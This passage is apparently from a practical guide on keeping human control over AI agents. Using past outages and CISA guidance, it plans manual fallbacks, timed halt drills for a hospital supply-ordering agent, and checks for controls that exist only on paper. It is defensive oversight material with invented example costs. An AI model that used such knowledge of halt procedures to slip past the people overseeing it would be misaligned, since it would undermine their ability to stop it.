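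The companies had to operate the substations by hand for far longer than the outage lasted. They were still doing so more than two months later, because the attackers had ruined the devices that linked the substations to the control rooms. A deployer should therefore plan for relief shifts as well as for the first few hours.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, publishes the account of a US interagency team that travelled to Ukraine to interview staff at the affected companies. *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* advises organisations to practise contingency plans that assume the control system is actively working against them. A hospital following this advice would want a plan that still works when the agent's dashboard shows nothing wrong.

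### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Ransomware began encrypting the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with about 35,000 employees, around midnight on 19 March 2019. A worker at an operations centre in Hungary realised what was happening two hours later, according to BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom*. He followed a scripted procedure and took the whole company's network offline, including email and payroll. The script let him make a very expensive decision quickly, but the company had already lost 500 servers and 2,700 PCs.

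When ransomware hit Norsk Hydro, some of its 170 plants stopped and others switched to manual operation (Briggs, 2019, *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency*). According to Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, most factories could keep running because their production did not depend directly on the shared computer platform. But they could not run for long without customer lists and order books.

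Norsk Hydro's worst-affected division, Extruded Solutions, shapes aluminium to each customer's order. Two days after the attack, it was running at about half of normal capacity, the company announced. After a week it had reached 70 to 80 percent, though its Building Systems unit was almost at a standstill, according to Norsk Hydro's *Update on cyber attack March 26* (2019). By 5 April most of the company was producing at or near normal levels, but billing and reporting were still delayed, Claims Journal's *Norsk Hydro's Production Near Normal after Cyber Attack* (2019) reported. The attack eventually cost more than $60 million.

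At the division's plant in Cressona, Pennsylvania, the machines could still press aluminium, but workers did not know which of the company's 50,000 dies (shaping tools) to use, because they normally relied on software for this. Staff asked customers to resend their orders by text or personal email. They printed the orders using old computers from a storeroom, and salespeople with no other work carried the paper to the factory floor.

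Paper copies made before the attack saved other sites much of this trouble. Hydro's *Employees find creative solutions in response to cyber-attack* describes a Belgian sales manager who happened to print the plant's entire order book hours before anyone identified the attack. A team in Hamburg had printed its list of 16,000 spare parts months earlier as part of an emergency plan. A hospital can take the same precaution at almost no cost.

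People made up for much of what was missing. Pensioners who lived near a plant in Magnor, Norway, came back to print and sort orders. They may have been especially useful because they remembered working with less software, but a company that automated a job twenty years ago can't count on finding people like that.

### The CrowdStrike failure, July 2024

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty software update to customers' Windows computers that made the affected machines crash and restart repeatedly. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines failed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but most of the crashed machines could not stay on long enough to receive the correction.

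Someone usually had to go to each machine, start it in a restricted mode and delete one file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations had stored those keys on servers that had crashed too. Microsoft soon published a USB repair tool that made the job quicker, but someone still had to plug it into each machine.

CrowdStrike understood the fault and had published a repair, but could not apply it remotely. The work required little skill but many people. If a hospital had 400 crashed computers and each took 15 minutes to repair, the work would take 100 hours. Ten people could finish it in ten hours, while one technician would need more than two weeks. CrowdStrike reported that over 97 percent of its Windows installations were back online by 25 July.

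Restarting the computers did not always restore normal operations. Delta Air Lines said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. It cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and took longer to recover than its main rivals. Its software for assigning crews had fallen far behind events and could not catch up. The hospital could have a similar problem if it restored the supply agent on Thursday with Monday's stock figures.

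Someone would need to visit delivery robots or a harness on the hospital's own computers, but not an agent that runs entirely in a vendor's data centre.

### What CISA and its partners advise

None of these three failures began with an AI agent, but *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* applies similar lessons to AI. CISA published it in December 2025 with eight partner agencies, including the cybersecurity authorities of Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as a dam's gates or a building's ventilation.

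The guidance advises operators to have failsafe mechanisms that return any AI-enabled process to traditional automation or manual control. They should set thresholds for this switch in advance, such as a minimum accuracy for the AI system. They should also add instructions for bypassing or replacing the AI to their existing emergency procedures, so that staff don't have to look for a separate AI manual.

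CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. It suggests teaching them to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses. Buyers should ask whether a product can work without constant access to the vendor's cloud, and the operator should control when AI features are on or off. The agencies are particularly wary of large language models, which underlie most current agents and in their view "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such settings.

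The guidance is voluntary and leaves each operator to choose its own thresholds. Its most useful suggestion for an ordinary deployer may be to fall back on traditional automation rather than do everything by hand. The hospital's stock software could apply a fixed rule, such as ordering 40 boxes of gloves whenever fewer than 60 remain. The rule would work poorly if demand rose suddenly, but it would save the buyer from placing most routine orders.

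### Building a manual fallback

The hospital should first decide the minimum service it must maintain without the agent. The supply agent places about 200 orders a day. If a buyer needs six minutes to place each one by hand, all 200 would take 20 hours, or nearly three working days for one person. If only 40 of the orders are for items that would run out within two days, one buyer can place those in four hours.

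The other 160 orders can wait briefly. After two days, the hospital would have postponed 320 orders, which would take another 32 hours to place, and many would have become urgent. So one buyer can run the fallback alone for about two days before she needs help. The plan should name the people who will join her and those who will take over their usual work.

A lower standard of work may be acceptable for a while. Norsk Hydro had to pay 5,000 employees in Brazil two days after the attack, so it repeated the previous month's payments and excluded people who had since left. Its chief information officer estimated that the payments were about 90 percent accurate. Late wages would have done more harm than errors that the company could correct the next month. The hospital could likewise order standard quantities for every ward, but it should not accept the same error rate for drugs or blood.

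The buyer then needs the information that the agent normally supplies. A printed folder could contain:

- each supplier's telephone number and the hospital's account number;
- the usual quantity of every essential item, stated in boxes as well as cartons;
- the latest stock count and all outstanding orders; and
- blank order forms.

Someone should print the stock count and outstanding orders every night, because they go out of date much faster than the rest of the folder. A laptop that holds the same files and is never connected to the hospital's network would be easier to search, as long as somebody keeps it charged.

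Staff also need practice using the folder, because unused skills fade. Every three months, the buyers could place a whole morning's orders from it with the agent off. The first time, they will probably find a disconnected number or a missing form, and it is much better to find these during a planned exercise than when the agent has failed.

Once the director has authorised the restart, staff should enter the manual orders in the stock system so that the agent does not repeat them, count a sample of shelves, and delete anything still waiting in the agent's queue. The agent could then propose orders for one ward, with a buyer checking them, before it takes on the others. Norsk Hydro was similarly cautious, building a separate network of clean computers and moving each old machine across only after checking it.

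### Running a drill

A drill tests whether the overseer would notice a fault, stop the agent and keep the wards supplied, using the hospital's written halt sequence. The first drill should be an announced rehearsal, so that people can learn the procedure before anyone measures them. Later drills should come without warning, though staff should know that the hospital runs them.

1. **Make the fault harmless.** Someone outside the purchasing department acts as drill controller. She changes a catalogue entry so that the agent orders cartons instead of boxes, and diverts the agent's orders to a dummy supplier. The ordering screen looks normal to the buyer. Another buyer, who knows about the drill, places the day's genuine orders.

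2. **Agree when to abandon the drill.** A real shortage, an urgent request from a ward or a second, unplanned fault should end it at once. The director of operations knows the date and can call it off.

3. **Cut the vendor's line in one run.** The controller blocks the vendor's connection at the hospital's firewall before she introduces the fault. If the buyer telephones the vendor, a colleague answers and leaves her on hold, as Waymo left San Francisco's dispatchers. The buyer passes only if she can halt the agent anyway.

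4. **Take the times from the records.** The system logs give the first wrong order, the withdrawal of the credentials and the last order to leave. An observer notes when the buyer first voiced a doubt and when she decided to act. People's own estimates afterwards are much less reliable.

5. **Carry on past the halt.** The drill ends when the buyer has found every wrong order and placed the first essential orders from the folder. Stopping the clock when the agent stops would leave the fallback untested.

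SANS and E-ISAC recommend rehearsing how to sever remote access quickly, and the third step applies this to a vendor's access. That step is easier at sites that follow CISA's older advice that the operator should control remote access and limit how long it lasts. A hospital that opens the vendor's connection only for maintenance already knows what happens when the connection is closed.

This kind of test is too dangerous to run on some live agents. If an agent controls a hospital's ventilation system, the hospital should introduce the fault into a simulated copy. This still tests the overseer's decision and the controls, but it cannot fully test whether she would notice the fault during ordinary work, because she will know she is using a simulator.

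### Reading the times

Suppose that the first unannounced drill produces these results. The buyer takes 4 minutes to notice the fault and 3 minutes to decide. She revokes the credentials in 1 minute, but orders already in the queue keep going out for 2 minutes more. The agent places 30 orders an hour, and the catalogue error affects all of them:

(4 + 3 + 1 + 2) ÷ 60 × 30 = 5 wrong orders

She would have to reverse five orders in a real incident. The hospital can shorten each step, at costs invented for this example.

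| Step | Now | Improvement | Afterwards | Cost | Cost per minute saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 4 min | An alarm for unusual quantities | 1 min | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Deciding | 3 min | A card by the screen listing the reasons to halt, with a short practice | 1 min | $100 | $50 |
| Revoking credentials | 1 min | One command that closes every account | 30 sec | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Queued orders | 2 min | A queue that the buyer can empty | 0 min | $1,500 | $750 |

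Deciding is the cheapest step to shorten. The buyer was probably asking herself whether the order was odd enough to justify a halt, and a written rule can answer that beforehand. The card cuts the total time to 8 minutes and the number of wrong orders to four. Adding the queue control cuts wrong orders to three. The single command is poor value here, although it might be worth buying for an agent with thirty accounts.

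The alarm saves the most time, but it costs more and will sometimes go off when nothing is wrong. It is the better purchase when the fault is hard to see. Suppose only 5 percent of the 1,000 weekly orders are wrong and the buyer takes two weeks to notice. By then the agent has placed 100 wrong orders, and deciding two minutes faster would make no practical difference. The hospital should run drills on at least one obvious fault and one subtle one before it spends the money.

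A single drill tests only one person on one day, so four drills a year, on different shifts and with different overseers, would give a fairer picture. The hospital should pay as much attention to the slowest result as to the average, since a real fault may occur when the slowest overseer is on duty.

### Drills in operating theatres and on Austin's streets

Surgical teams already practise moving a machine out of the way in an emergency. In robot-assisted surgery, the surgeon sits at a console a few metres from the patient and controls mechanical arms, which hold instruments inserted into the patient's body through narrow tubes. If the patient's heart stops, the team can't work freely until it has detached the arms and moved the robot, a procedure surgeons call emergency undocking.

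Huser and colleagues (2014), in *Simulated Life-Threatening Emergency During Robot-Assisted Surgery*, put six complete teams through such an emergency in a real operating theatre, with a full-size patient simulator attached to the robot. The teams took 417 seconds on average to restore a stable circulation, and 224 seconds when they repeated the exercise some weeks later.

Staff in the first round also could not move the robot away, because they had removed the tubes from the patient but not from the robot. A written procedure could easily miss this problem. The study had only six teams and used the same emergency both times, so it cannot show how much faster they would have been in a different crisis. It does support timing every step and repeating the drill. It also tested nurses, surgeons and the anaesthetist together. If a hospital drills only the buyer, it won't find out whether the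 stores staff know what to do when she phones.

On 3 September 2026, Tesla put dozens of Cybercab robotaxis without steering wheels or brake pedals into service in Austin, Texas (ABC News, *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service in bet riders lose 'no control' fears*, 2026). Emergency crews there have had to learn the new vehicle quickly. Anyone who needs to drive a Cybercab in an emergency must use a touchscreen (Tsui, *Instead Of A Steering Wheel, The Tesla Cybercab Uses An On-Screen Joystick*, 2026).

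The Cybercab's touchscreen might not work if a firefighter's hands are gloved, sweaty or dirty, or if the car is damaged (Chemello, 2026, *Tesla Cybercab's Touchscreen Is Already Proving To Be A Problem*). Texas firefighters have asked federal regulators to require a steering wheel in self-driving cars (Wilkins, 2026, *Firefighters Say There's a Glaring Issue With Tesla's Cybercab*). By the end of September, Austin's first responders had completed training on the Cybercab ahead of expected severe weather (Leh, 2026, *Austin first responders train to handle Tesla Cybercabs as severe weather approaches*).

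Training before a storm makes sense because bad weather could strand many cars at once, as the blackout did in San Francisco. Crews could then take a timed test in wet gloves, with the car's connection cut, and compare their times with those from two earlier incidents. The officer who moved a Waymo car near the Austin shooting took about a minute and a half, and the deputy in Dallas waited about three and a half minutes to get control of one. If a trained crew cannot move a Cybercab in a similar time, the car's controls are probably at fault, and more training is unlikely to help.

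### Signs that a control exists only on paper

An inspector, or a new manager, can often tell within a morning whether a hospital could really stop its agent. These are bad signs:

- **The overseer's credentials have expired.** Administrator passwords often lapse when nobody uses them. The inspector should ask the person on duty to log in while he watches, and to suspend a test account.

- **Only one person knows the procedure.** The inspector should visit on that person's day off. A second name on the duty board proves little if its owner has never halted the agent.

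- **Nobody has stopped the real agent for a year.** The agent may have worked perfectly, but staff may also be afraid to stop it. A planned halt on a quiet morning would show whether the control still works after a year of updates.

- **Managers announce every drill in advance.** The overseer is then already looking for a fault, so the drill hardly measures how long she takes to notice one. In the example above, that was the longest step.

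- **The instructions depend on the system that has failed.** A halt procedure on the hospital's internal website is useless when the network is down, and so is a recovery key on a crashed server.

- **The drill records contain no times and no repairs.** Real drills nearly always uncover something, such as a wrong telephone number or an account missing from the inventory. If five reports in a row record complete success, the inspector should ask to watch the sixth.
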